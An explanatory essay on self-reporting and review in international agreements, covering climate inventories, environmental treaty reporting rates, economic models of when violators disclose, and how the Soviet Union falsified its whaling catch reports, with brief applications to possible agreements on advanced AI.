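# Self-reporting and transparency mechanisms when parties have strong incentives to conceal

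## What report-and-review is and what it assumes

Report-and-review is a compliance system in which each party to an agreement reports on its own conduct and others examine the report. Governments use it for greenhouse gases, ozone-depleting chemicals, whaling, labour standards, torture and much else. The political scientists Creamer and Simmons observe in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019) that international regulatory agreements depend largely on self-reporting, and that scholars know almost nothing about whether or how it works. The system is cheap and fairly easy to agree on, but the party that knows most about a violation is usually the one that committed it. This matters most when a government would lose money, standing or a weapon by telling the truth. An agreement on advanced AI could be such a case, since governments may develop these systems in classified programmes, whose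 existence or content is secret by law.

### One reporting cycle

The climate regime includes all the steps. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, a government compiles a national inventory, its own account of its greenhouse gas emissions and removals by source and year. It also files a biennial transparency report on progress towards the climate target the country set for itself. The first reports were due at the end of 2024.

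The rules on what to report, and how, come first. Inventories follow guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, which divide an economy into sectors and categories. The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, a coordinating body for space agencies, explains the arithmetic in CEOS's *Pilot Top-down Carbon Dioxide and Methane Budgets*. For most categories a statistician takes a measured activity, such as litres of oil burned, multiplies it by an assumed emission factor, and adds up the results:

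E = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

Here each A is the amount of one activity in a year, and each F is the mass of gas emitted per unit of that activity. If a country burns 10 billion litres of diesel in a year, at roughly 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide per litre, the inventory entry for diesel is about 27 million tonnes. For forests and soils, the statistician may instead sample changes in carbon stocks directly.

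The activity figures come from refineries, power companies, customs offices and farm surveys. A national agency collects them, fills the gaps and does the calculations. A ministry then sends the result to the UN climate secretariat in Bonn, which checks that the required parts are there and publishes the submission. In the expert review that follows, a team of specialists from other countries examines the submission's methods and completeness. The team works from documents and the government's answers to its questions, sometimes during a visit to the country. It has no authority to make unannounced visits to power stations to read the meters.

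Other governments can then question the reporting government in an open session. If a party fails to submit a mandatory report, a committee under Article 15 of the Agreement can take up the case. The committee can offer advice or help the party find aid, but it imposes no penalty. Every five years the parties assess their collective progress in a Global Stocktake, for which the inventories are a main input.

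Older environmental treaties use a simpler form of the same cycle. The US General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, examined eight of them in *International Environment* (1992). The report describes a process in which a designated national authority reports to a secretariat, which compiles and circulates the reports, and any party that has fallen short faces pressure from its peers and the public. This pressure is the main means of enforcement because no body above the states can compel them to comply, and it is limited by what the reports contain.

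### Four assumptions

The report-and-review cycle produces true information year after year only if the reporter knows the facts and reports them in good faith, the reviewer could notice a false report, and the response to bad news does not leave the reporter worse off for being honest.

Report-and-review assumes that the reporting party knows the correct figure. People tend to overlook this assumption, and it often fails. CEOS notes that carbon dioxide from burning fuel is fairly easy to estimate, because chemists know how much carbon the fuel holds and nearly all of it oxidises. Emissions and removals from land use are much harder to estimate because the processes are so varied, which means even an honest government can report a badly wrong figure for its forests.

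The less able reviewers are to notice a falsehood, the more they must rely on the reporting party's good faith. In the diesel example, a ministry that understated the litres burned by a tenth would report 24.3 million tonnes instead of 27 million, with the right emission factor, the right method and correct arithmetic. A reviewer who checked the method would find nothing wrong. To catch the ministry, the reviewer needs an independent estimate of the same quantity, made from data the ministry does not control. Atmospheric measurements might supply one, although CEOS says its own pilot budgets are not yet accurate or detailed enough to serve as an independent check.

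Report-and-review also assumes that the response to an honest admission won't discourage others from reporting honestly. If a government is sanctioned for admitting a shortfall, the next government has a reason to misstate its numbers, and how strong a reason depends on its chance of being found out. The climate committee's lack of penalties therefore makes some sense, though it also means that a party loses little by ignoring the committee.

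The well-known failures of report-and-review have different causes. Soviet whaling fleets knowingly misreported their catches, and no outsider was in a position to notice because the inspectors on board were also Soviet nationals. Many fishing states do not know what their small boats land, so even their honest reports would be inaccurate. Greenhouse gas inventories have a similar problem where standard emission factors miss leaks. In Argentina, the official inflation rate was not reported in good faith, but private economists could see from 2007 that it was too low. In Greece, honest reporting put the head of the statistics agency at legal risk, since prosecutors pursued the official for revising the deficit upwards. The Soviet Union built a secret biological weapons programme under a treaty that had no inspectors.

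A national-security exemption is unusual because it need not violate any of the four assumptions. If an agreement lets a government leave out its classified work, the government can file an accurate report that omits the activity the other parties care about most.

### Four kinds of bad report

A reviewer who finds a problem with a party's reporting has to work out what kind of problem it is. A missing report calls for a reminder, an honest error for technical help, a vague figure for a sharper question, and a falsified figure for an investigation. These problems can be hard for the reviewer to tell apart.

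GAO counted missing reports, which are the easiest reporting problem to count. Seven of the eight agreements it studied were in force, and the figures below show the state of reporting at various dates between February 1990 and January 1991.

| Agreement | Parties due to report | Parties that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling Convention | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Nitrogen Oxides Protocol (air pollution) | 17 | 16 | 94% |
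| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 65 | 52 | 80% |
| Tropical Timber Agreement | 47 | 22 | 47% |
| London Dumping Convention (waste at sea) | 64 | 19 | 30% |
| CITES (trade in endangered species) | 104 | 25 | 24% |
| MARPOL (pollution from ships) | 57 | 13 | 23% |

Low reporting rates are a poor measure of concealment, because parties also fail to report for other reasons. Of the 33 developing countries in the London Dumping Convention, 31 had sent no report, which secretariat officials attributed to a lack of money, equipment and trained staff. One developing country had a single official and two consultants to inspect ships under MARPOL. Rich countries missed deadlines too. The United States was among 14 industrialised countries that had sent no dumping report as of April 1990. It sent one in March 1991, and officials blamed scattered records and low priority. The State Department objected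 that a draft of the GAO study treated incomplete reporting as a sign of incomplete compliance. GAO answered that it was claiming only that nobody could judge compliance from such reports. That seems right, and it also means that a party with something to hide can benefit from not reporting, because one more missing report attracts no suspicion when so many are late or absent.

Some reports contain honest errors or vague figures. Of the 52 parties that answered under the Montreal Protocol, 29 gave complete data, 16 gave partial data and seven said they had none. A group of experts looked into the reasons and found that some customs systems lumped the controlled chemicals together with others, so the government could not separate them. Some importing companies also treated the data as confidential and kept it from customs officers. A blank or a rough total in a national report can therefore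 come from a weak statistical office or from a firm guarding its trade secrets, and the secretariat cannot tell which from the report alone.

Sometimes the agreement itself is vague. Parties to the timber agreement set a goal that by 2000 all tropical timber in trade should come from "sustainably" managed forests, but they had not defined the word for the purpose of compliance. A government could report good progress and nobody could show that it was wrong. For a party that wants to conceal something, a vague report is safer than a lie because later discoveries can't prove it false.

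Falsification differs from honest error only in intent, which a reviewer cannot see in the reported figures. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, and an honest reporter will usually correct one when a reviewer points it out, whereas false figures lean in the reporter's favour and tend to come with refusals to share the underlying data. These clues are imperfect because officials have less reason to look for mistakes that make their ministry look good, so honest errors can lean the same way.

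Whaling has a perfect reporting score in the table. By 1989 only countries that caught whales for aboriginal subsistence or for science had to report, and all six gave complete information on the number and type of whales caught. Because the score is based on a count of reports received, it would have been the same if all six reports had been complete but false.

### Why governments accepted self-reporting

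Report-and-review dates back at least to 1919, when the Treaty of Versailles required members of the new International Labour Organization to report on how they applied labour conventions. Later treaties adopted the practice even when some negotiators thought poorly of it. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) traces this disagreement through the drafting of the human rights treaties. In the 1965 debate on the convention against racial discrimination, several countries, including Sweden, the Netherlands and France, regarded state reports as meaningless unless individuals could also petition. The final treaty made reports compulsory but allowed individual petitions only against states that chose to accept them.

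Sovereignty explains most of that outcome. When governments drafted the torture convention in the early 1980s, some wanted a strong committee because "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful" (quoted from the record by Creamer and Simmons), while others resisted giving any such body "extensive jurisdiction". GAO heard a related argument that stricter compliance mechanisms would leave an environmental treaty with fewer members and weaker obligations. Negotiators who believe this will choose self-reports from many countries over inspections of a few.

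Report-and-review also costs less than inspection. In 1990, the eight environmental secretariats each had between 4 and 20 staff and annual budgets from under $1 million to about $3 million. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which does send inspectors into nuclear facilities, had about 208 inspectors that year and spent about $58.6 million on safeguards, its programme for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

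Reporting also benefits the government that does it. Under the Montreal Protocol, consumption data identified the developing countries that qualified for financial and technical help, so a government that wanted the help had good reason to measure its consumption. A ministry can also use an inventory to see where its country's emissions come from. And because compliance can be expensive, each government wants to see that its competitors are bearing the cost too, but it can hardly ask them to report while refusing to do so itself.

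### Does reporting do any good?

A party's incentive to misreport depends largely on how the information will be used. In *Sources of Transparency* (1998), Ronald Mitchell distinguishes effectiveness-oriented information systems, which are used to judge whether an agreement is solving its problem, from compliance-oriented ones, which are used to judge whether each party is meeting its commitments. A government has little reason to falsify a figure that will only be added to a world total, but more reason to do so if the figure will also be used to judge its compliance. Climate inventories are used for both purposes. Reporting can still be poor when compliance isn't being judged. Nobody used the timber reports for that purpose, yet fewer than half the parties filed on time, many of them with inaccurate figures.

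Sceptics object that reports go unchecked. GAO found that secretariats generally had neither the authority nor the resources to verify the reports they received. The dumping secretariat published a yearly summary of permits without checking any of it. *Verification of International Environmental Agreements* (Ausubel and Victor, 1992) took up the same gap. Some secretariat officials told GAO they believed they knew enough to detect any major problem, but without verification they had little means of finding out if they were wrong. CITES was the partial exception. Its secretariat paid an outside body, the Wildlife Trade Monitoring Unit, to analyse the trade data, published the violations that turned up, and could recommend that parties stop trading with an offender. It presumably helped that CITES covers both import and export certificates, so two governments may hold records of the same shipment.

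These figures are more than thirty years old, and reporting under the Montreal Protocol, for example, later became nearly complete. But higher filing rates do not resolve the complaint about checking.

Creamer and Simmons ask whether reporting improves conduct. *The Proof Is in the Process* starts from research that associates reporting to human rights bodies with better practices, and documents four mechanisms that could explain the association. Roughly, elite socialization means that officials who prepare reports and answer a committee's questions absorb its standards; learning and capacity building means that ministries learn to collect facts they never had; domestic mobilization means that campaigners at home use the report and the committee's comments against the government; and law development means that the comments build up into a body of law. Their torture study, which uses original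 data on reports to the Committee Against Torture, finds that the process influences how pervasive torture and inhumane treatment are.

Selection may explain the finding, since governments that report often and carefully could be the ones that had already decided to reform. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not quite remove it. Even if the finding is right, it is compatible with everything the sceptics say, because a report can change behaviour without anyone at the secretariat verifying any of it.

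*Transparency for governance* (Mitchell, 2011) distinguishes policies that work by disclosure, which give the public better information about an actor's behaviour, from policies that work by education, which give the actor better information about its own behaviour. The distinction matters for concealment because education does nothing to a government that already knows what it is doing and means to continue. Disclosure can still work on such a government, provided that somebody outside it can contradict the report. In human rights, victims, their families and lawyers, and local journalists can often do this. The International Labour Organization builds this check in by having governments send their reports for comment to representatives of workers and employers, who may well know what goes on in the factories. Whaling in the Southern Ocean has no such witnesses outside the fleet, and the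 staff of a secret laboratory can go to prison for talking.

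## When it pays to disclose a violation

A government that no outsider can contradict may still report its own violation if it expects to lose more by hiding it. Economists have studied this choice in polluting firms and other lawbreakers, and a little algebra is enough to apply much of what they found to treaties.

### The disclosure condition

Suppose a government runs a factory that makes a banned chemical. If it confesses, it incurs a penalty d and has to close the factory, which loses it a further amount v. This is the concealment value, or what a party loses, apart from any penalty, when a hidden activity becomes known and has to stop. If the government keeps quiet, somebody discovers the factory with probability p, and the government then incurs a penalty c and also loses v. If nobody discovers the factory, the government loses nothing.

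Confessing costs d + v for certain. Keeping quiet costs c + v with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p(c + v). A party that wants the lower expected cost will disclose when

d + v ≤ p(c + v)

Moving v to the right-hand side gives the largest penalty under which disclosure still pays:

d ≤ pc − (1 − p)v

Here pc is the expected penalty for staying silent, and (1 − p)v is the expected loss from confessing, because a silent party keeps its factory with probability 1 − p.

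Take p = 0.2 and c = 100. If the activity has no value left to lose (v = 0), the violator will accept any disclosure penalty up to 20. With v = 10, the limit falls to 12. With v = 50, it is −20, so the other parties would have to pay the violator 20 to confess.

If the agreement has no penalty for disclosure, d is zero and the condition becomes p ≥ v/(c + v). The table shows that threshold for a discovery penalty of 100, and the discovery penalty needed if p stayed at 0.2.

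| Concealment value v | Highest d that works (p = 0.2, c = 100) | Lowest p that works (d = 0, c = 100) | Lowest c that works (d = 0, p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.09 | 40 |
| 50 | −20 | 0.33 | 200 |
| 900 | −700 | 0.90 | 3,600 |

The condition simplifies two models of law enforcement that economists developed independently. Arun Malik's *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993) covers firms whose emissions depend partly on chance. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) covers harmful acts in general. In the second model, an offender confesses if the certain penalty for confessing is no larger than pc. The model omits v because the offender has already had the benefit of the act and keeps it either way. That suits a chemical spill that has ended. But a secret laboratory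 is worth most to its owner in the years ahead, so the condition for treaties must include v.

### Why a discount for confession saves money

Kaplow and Shavell's main result concerns where to set d. Suppose inspectors visit a fifth of 1,000 firms, and each violator they catch faces a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 20, so a firm breaks the rule if it gains more than that. Suppose 300 firms do. Without self-reporting, the inspectors make 200 visits.

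Now the regulator offers a penalty of just under 20 to any firm that confesses. The 300 violators confess. Hardly any other firm starts to break the rule, because the expected penalty has barely changed. Inspectors can maintain the same deterrence by visiting a fifth of the remaining 700 firms, which takes 140 visits instead of 200. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, because they face a certain penalty instead of a chance of a larger one.

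A much bigger discount would also bring confessions, but it would weaken deterrence somewhat. If the regulator cut d to 5, every firm that stood to gain between 5 and 20 would break the rule, confess and pay. Kaplow and Shavell therefore put the best d at pc or slightly below it. The same reasoning applies when concealment has a value. At v = 10 and d = 12, confessing and keeping quiet both cost the violator 22.

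In a version with several grades of offence, they find that the authority should most often examine those who report no offence and should not examine those who confess to the worst. An expert review that spends its time on the shortcomings a government has admitted does the opposite. However, if every violator confesses, inspectors will find nothing at the other 700 firms year after year. A finance ministry might then cut the budget for these visits, even though violators would stop confessing without them.

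Self-reporting doesn't always save money. Kaplow and Shavell show that when offences are small and numerous, processing confessions can cost more than the inspections they replace. Still, the general conclusion has held up in related models. *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with Self-Reporting Requirement* credits Malik and others with also finding that self-reporting reduces monitoring costs because the regulator can target its monitoring better. In *Truth or Consequences*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) find that lower fines can increase compliance when firms must report and the regulator has the power to make them comply. The likely reason is that heavy fines on admitted violations encourage firms to lie, which keeps the regulator from learning about violations and correcting them.

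### What polluting firms confessed to

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a similar scheme, its Audit Policy, which lowers punitive fines for firms that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them.

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations firms disclosed under the policy were typically minor, and were more likely to concern reporting duties than those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosure condition predicts this pattern, since a firm that forgot to file a form loses almost nothing by filing it late, while a firm that has to rebuild a smokestack has a large v. But the pattern doesn't prove that the condition explains firms' behavior, because firms that audit themselves may have cleaner plants, and an internal audit may find missing paperwork more easily than excess emissions.

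The risk of detection seems to matter as well. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Some of these facilities may just have had more to confess. But a recent inspection is also likely to raise a manager's estimate of p, the probability of detection, and the decision to disclose depends on that estimate. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some offenders stay silent in practice because they underestimate the risk, others because they don't know that what they did was an offence, and others because they know from their own circumstances that nobody is likely to find out. The last group is the troubling one for a treaty, because the violators who are best able to hide have the least reason to confess.

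### When the stakes are high

The bottom row of the table is closer to the case of a weapon or a decisive technology. A government that values its secret programme at 900, nine times the penalty for being caught, won't give it up in return for an amnesty unless it thinks discovery is at least 90% likely. Many treaties already set d at or near zero by offering advice or aid instead of punishment. A government that confesses under such a treaty avoids most or all of the penalty but still loses the programme, which it values far more.

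A negative penalty, which would mean paying for confessions, is a poor solution. At p = 0.2 the payment would be 700, which would give other governments a reason to start programmes so that they could be paid to disclose them. Kaplow and Shavell say in a note that rewards for truthfulness might in theory improve on their scheme, but that this is contrary to actual practice.

Raising the discovery penalty c lowers the necessary p, but slowly. Doubling c from 100 to 200 lowers it only from 0.90 to 0.82, and even when c is 1,000, p still has to be 0.47. Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty at roughly the offender's wealth. For a state, the cap is whatever other states are prepared to impose. Embargoes and military threats also hurt the countries that make them, so a government may doubt that it would ever face the full penalty.

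Negotiators could also try to reduce v by letting a party keep part of the activity in a declared and supervised form, so that it loses less by confessing. In the example above, cutting v from 50 to 10 does more than abolishing the disclosure penalty. At 50, the party would have to be paid 20 to disclose, while at 10 it would disclose even if fined up to 12. This only works if the supervised version serves the party's reason for wanting the activity. A government that wants a programme because its rivals don't know about it will place very little value on a declared version.

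The incentive to disclose therefore depends heavily on detection, and p can be lower than it looks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a violator needs to get past only one of the system's checks and will choose the weakest, so it puts the detection probability of the whole system at roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites and 20% of those at undeclared ones, a rational violator builds an undeclared site, and p is 0.2. This is an approximation, since the undeclared site might be too expensive or the violator might spread small violations over several places.

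Detection also has to come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models when either of two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development would secretly continue it. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side never answers, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and the race resumes. A country that cheats therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so cheating is worse than restraint on average if the probability of timely detection is above 0.7/(1.5 + 0.7), or about 32%. This is the ratio v/(c + v) again, assuming that a country that discloses its violation can return to the benefits of restraint.

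Gan warns that at the 32% detection threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Gan also warns that this kind of deterrence depends on the other government calculating correctly and having the payoffs one thinks it has. On Gan's formula, reducing the success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

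The other warning is that cheating gets harder to catch in time as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a country that starts to cheat later catches up faster. The time available to notice and respond shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. If monitoring stayed at its initial level, the chance of catching the cheat in time would fall from 32% to about 17%. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values a country places on survival and on strategic control. The model counts the resources used for monitoring but omits the harm that inspection can do to a country's security. In other agreements too, p has to count only discovery that happens while the other parties can still respond.

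### How little a clean report reveals

If governments with a lot at stake rarely confess, reviewers will mostly receive clean reports, whether or not the parties are cheating. A reviewer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out how much weight to give a clean report.

Suppose 10% of parties cheat. Of the cheats, 95% file a clean report and the rest confess, and every honest party files a clean report. The probability that a party with a clean report is a cheat is then

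(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.095

In a group of 1,000 parties, 100 would be cheats and 900 would be honest. All the honest parties and 95 of the cheats would file clean reports, so 95 of the 995 clean reports would be false. A clean report should therefore lower the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a party is cheating from 10% to about 9.5%.

Even a mediocre independent check can lower suspicion by more than ten times as much as the report did. If the check catches 60% of the cheats who filed clean reports and never accuses an honest party, it catches 57 of the 95 and misses 38. Cheats then make up about 4% of the 938 parties that pass both the report and the check.

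Real checks raise false alarms. If this one also wrongly flagged 5% of the honest parties, it would flag 45 of them along with the 57 cheats, so 44% of the flagged parties would be honest. A committee that knows this will hesitate to punish on a flag alone, which will lower every party's estimate of c.

The figure of 95% depends on how many cheats find it in their interest to disclose. If better detection and a lighter penalty for disclosure led half of the cheats to confess, only 50 of the 950 remaining clean reports would be false, or about 5%. In Kaplow and Shavell's ideal scheme, all the cheats confess, so a clean report is as good as proof of compliance. Self-reports therefore become informative when enforcement is already good, which limits their value in a treaty that adopted them because enforcement wasn't possible.

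### When silence counts as an admission

An argument that economists call unravelling suggests that reviewers could learn a lot without penalties by assuming the worst about whatever a party leaves out. Sanford Grossman set it out in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does.

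Suppose five governments have pipelines that leak 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tonnes of gas. Each has a sealed meter and can show the reading or keep it private. If all five keep their readings private, an outsider will assume that each leaks the average, 30 tonnes. The governments at 10 and 20 look worse than they are, so they show their meters. The average among the other three is 40, so the government at 30 shows its meter too. That leaves an average of 45, so the government at 40 does the same. The government at 50 has no reason to show its meter, but an outsider can infer its reading because it is the only one still silent.

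In Milgrom's version, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" towards anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom lists a regulated firm facing its regulator as another case. The result depends on strong conditions: communication is free, the buyer can tell when something is missing, and the salesman can hide facts but cannot misstate them.

Treaty reports often fail the last of these conditions. Without the sealed meter, the government that leaks 50 tonnes would report 10, as would the others, and a reader would learn nothing from any of the reports. The problem is worse when a party has to show that it is *not* doing something. No meter reading can prove that a government has no secret laboratory anywhere on its territory. An honest government can only say so, and a government with a laboratory can say the same. Inspection could supply the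 proof, but it may also expose military secrets unrelated to the agreement, so a government can have an innocent reason to refuse.

Unravelling also fails when the audience doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but wouldn't help competitors. Economists take from this work the explanation that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

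In the pipeline example, suppose that half of all governments have never installed a meter, and that outsiders can't tell which. Most silent governments then don't know their own leaks, which average 30 tonnes. An outsider who reasons correctly will estimate a silent government's leak at about 34 tonnes, so governments that know they leak 40 or 50 are better off saying nothing, and only those that know they leak 30 or less come forward. GAO found the same kind of innocent silence when it counted missing dumping reports from countries without the staff to write them. Helping poor countries measure and report therefore also makes concealment somewhat harder for rich ones, because fewer governments are silent for innocent reasons.

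### What the model leaves out

The disclosure condition leaves out the work of producing a false report, which can be considerable. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for AI agents that have to justify their proposals under audit, and includes the effort of composing truthful and false reports. If a convincing fake takes more effort to produce than the truth, a lower probability of detection is enough to deter lying. (The printed inequality gives that difference in effort the opposite sign, which doesn't follow from the payoffs given just before it.) Reviewers can use this by asking for records that are easy to hand over if they exist and hard to invent, such as years of daily logs.

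Reputation is a bigger omission, and it can encourage or discourage disclosure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a reputational loss to the fine when modelling whether a firm will obey Indian data law. With its illustrative figures, the firm complies as long as the joint chance of a breach and of being caught for it exceeds about 3%, and the paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect matters more than the size of the fine. The effect on disclosure depends on whether confession damages a firm's reputation less than exposure does. With p = 0.2, c = 100 and v = 10 again, a reputational loss of 30 raises the highest workable d from 12 to 18 if only those who are found out suffer it. If the public condemns confessors just as harshly, the loss acts like extra concealment value, and the highest workable d falls to −12.

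There is some evidence that regulators treat violators better if they confess. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that American regulators shifted their enforcement away from firms that reported their own violations, and that firms which disclosed and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance. The model covers only a single decision, so it leaves out this continuing relationship. Stafford includes it in *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, and finds that gentler future treatment encourages firms to look for, fix and disclose accidental violations, but also that self-policing can sometimes replace deliberate compliance. The finding about accidental violations applies least to a state with a secret programme, because its violation is deliberate.

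Domestic politics affects the calculation because governments often leave office before their secrets come out. Suppose a hidden programme has a 60% chance of being exposed eventually, but only a 10% chance of being exposed before the present minister leaves office. With c = 100 and v = 10, a country acting in its long-run interest would accept a disclosure penalty of up to 56. The minister, who expects a successor to take the blame, would accept no more than 1. A change of government can reverse this, since a new leader may enjoy exposing what a rival did and may have no attachment to the programme.

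The ministry that signs the report may unknowingly file a false one, because a military service or an intelligence agency can hide an activity from its own government. The agency's officers get most of the benefit of concealment, in budgets and careers, while the treaty's penalties fall on the country as a whole. For the report to be accurate, those officers would have to benefit from disclosure too, and an amnesty that other states offer to the government does not protect an officer who would face trial at home.

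## How whaling nations falsified their catch reports

For about three decades, the Soviet ministry in charge of the whaling fleets knowingly sent false catch figures abroad. Nearly everyone who handled those figures earned more when the fleets killed more whales.

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which whaling nations created under a 1946 convention, set catch limits, seasons, closed areas and minimum lengths, and banned the hunting of some species. Each government had to place a national inspector on its factory ships, which processed whales caught by smaller catcher boats, and send its catch figures to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, which kept the commission's records. In *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (2011), Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell used formerly secret reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists to reconstruct how the Soviet Union got around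 these rules. They date the start of its illegal Antarctic catches to the 1948–49 season. In the previous two seasons, Norwegians had sailed on the Soviet factory ship *Slava* and could see what it caught.

### Targets and bonuses

The state planning committee, Gosplan, set monthly, annual and five-year production targets for every fleet. Crews earned a bonus of 25% of their salary for meeting a target and 60% for beating it by 20%. When a fleet fell short, its officers risked demotion and its worst-rated workers lost their places for the next season.

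A good season often led to a higher target. In 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossia* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tons, and it produced about 154,000. Planners measured output by the estimated weight of whole whales, so a carcass that arrived rotten and went straight overboard still counted. They usually ignored the scientists whose job was to recommend sustainable catches. In a secret report for 1967, scientists from two North Pacific fleets wrote that undersized whales made up 72% of one fleet's catch and 86% of the other's.

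Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* contrasts Soviet whaling with ordinary environmental crimes, in which the profit is obvious. The Soviet economy gained little from the whaling because there was no demand for many of the products. But the people who decided which whales to harpoon gained a good deal, so the concealment value v was high for the crews and their ministry even if it was low for the country.

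The inspectors had the same incentive. The ministry that ran the fleets appointed and paid them, and they received every kind of production bonus, including some that the scientists on board did not. In 1967 the inspectors with the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing the number of violations. They also wrote that the fleet would have missed its yearly target if it had followed the regulations strictly. That season the fleet killed 132 right whales, a protected species, and only one of those kills led to a fine.

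Some inspectors objected. In 1968 the inspector with the *Vladivostok* fleet cabled Moscow that the fleet was killing bowhead whales, which were also protected, and asked the captain to leave the area. The captain carried on for two weeks until the ministry ordered him to stop. The inspector's report for that season lists 869 violations, for which the ministry fined 21 people a total of 1,540 roubles, or about 73 roubles each. Average pay in one fleet a few years earlier was 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses, and an ordinary whaler could have covered such a fine with one monthly bonus. The captains and harpooners who paid the fines earned considerably more.

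### From the ship to the bureau

The fleets first kept accurate records. For each whale, the catcher crew filled in the front of a form called a whale passport with the whale's species and the time and position of the kill. On the factory ship, scientists filled in the back with the whale's sex, length and stomach contents, and whether a female was pregnant or producing milk. A seaman also entered the catch in a journal. The scientists used this information to predict where the fleets would find more whales. Keeping accurate records seemed safe because the state classified them all as secret, and even classified doctoral theses that drew on them.

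Every day or week, the inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling then "cleaned" the figures. They deleted protected species or replaced them with fin, sei or minke whales, which the fleets could usually take legally. They also deleted calves, nursing mothers, whales far below the minimum length, and legal species from closed areas or seasons. *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2009) describes a hunt in the Arabian Sea in which almost all the catches were illegal, including 238 humpbacks that a fleet on its way to the Antarctic killed in ten days in November 1966.

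At the end of the season the same two officers edited the whole record again, sometimes with the fleet's scientists, and left in a few violations to make it look realistic. The Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow then combined the figures from all the fleets and sent them to the bureau. Dmitry Tormosov, a biologist who had also worked as an inspector, recalled that fleets sometimes sent false data directly to the bureau. Ivashchenko and colleagues think it more likely that everything went through Moscow, because somebody had to make sure the combined figures stayed within the quota.

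Leaving illegal whales out of the reports would have been risky, because the reported catch had to account for the oil and meat each fleet brought home. The falsifiers therefore replaced them with invented legal whales. The inspectors with the *Dalniy Vostok* gave examples in their 1967 report: an undersized fin whale was recorded as a legal sei whale, a blue whale as a fin whale, and one right whale as two humpbacks.

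Changing a whale's length caused a similar problem because the fleets calculated output from a standard table that converted length to weight. Adding half a metre or a metre could make a slightly undersized whale legal, but it also inflated production. To compensate, they sometimes recorded larger whales as shorter than they were. With sperm whales, they could also report an undersized female as a legal male. Ivashchenko and Clapham explain in *What's the catch?* (2015) that this was more believable because males grow much larger than females and yield more oil.

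The falsification left traces in the data. Reported lengths bunched just above the legal minimum, with too few whales in the next size group, and the whales' other measurements no longer matched their lengths. Economists look for similar anomalies in government statistics they suspect are false.

Some fleets even falsified reports that only Soviet officials would read. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013), by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, compares several secret reports on the *Dalniy Vostok*'s 1967 season. The production report lists 267 humpbacks and no right whales, while the scientists and inspectors counted 36 humpbacks and 132 right whales. The difference of 231 humpbacks is close to the 264 that would have been added if each right whale had been reported as two humpbacks. The motive is unclear, since the report was secret and the commission had protected humpbacks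 too since 1966.

### The true catch

The table compares the catches that the Soviet Union reported with the corrected catches. It covers the Antarctic for 1946–86 and the North Pacific for 1948–79.

| Species | Antarctic, reported | Antarctic, killed | North Pacific, reported | North Pacific, killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
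| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 153,686 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |
| All species, including others | 185,778 | at least 338,336 | 169,638 | at least 190,183 |

The North Pacific total is a minimum because the true records for some years are missing. Adding an estimate of the sperm whales killed in those years raises it to 195,783. Ivashchenko and Clapham put the number of unreported whales worldwide at 178,811.

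Even a reviewer who knew the true total catch would have missed much of the fraud in the Soviet Union's North Pacific reports. The reported total was 89% of the true one, but the Soviet Union falsified the figures for 8 of the 12 species it hunted there. It reported nearly 5,000 more fin and sei whales than it killed, which offset part of the unreported catch in the total. It also gave the wrong sex or length for many of the sperm whales it reported.

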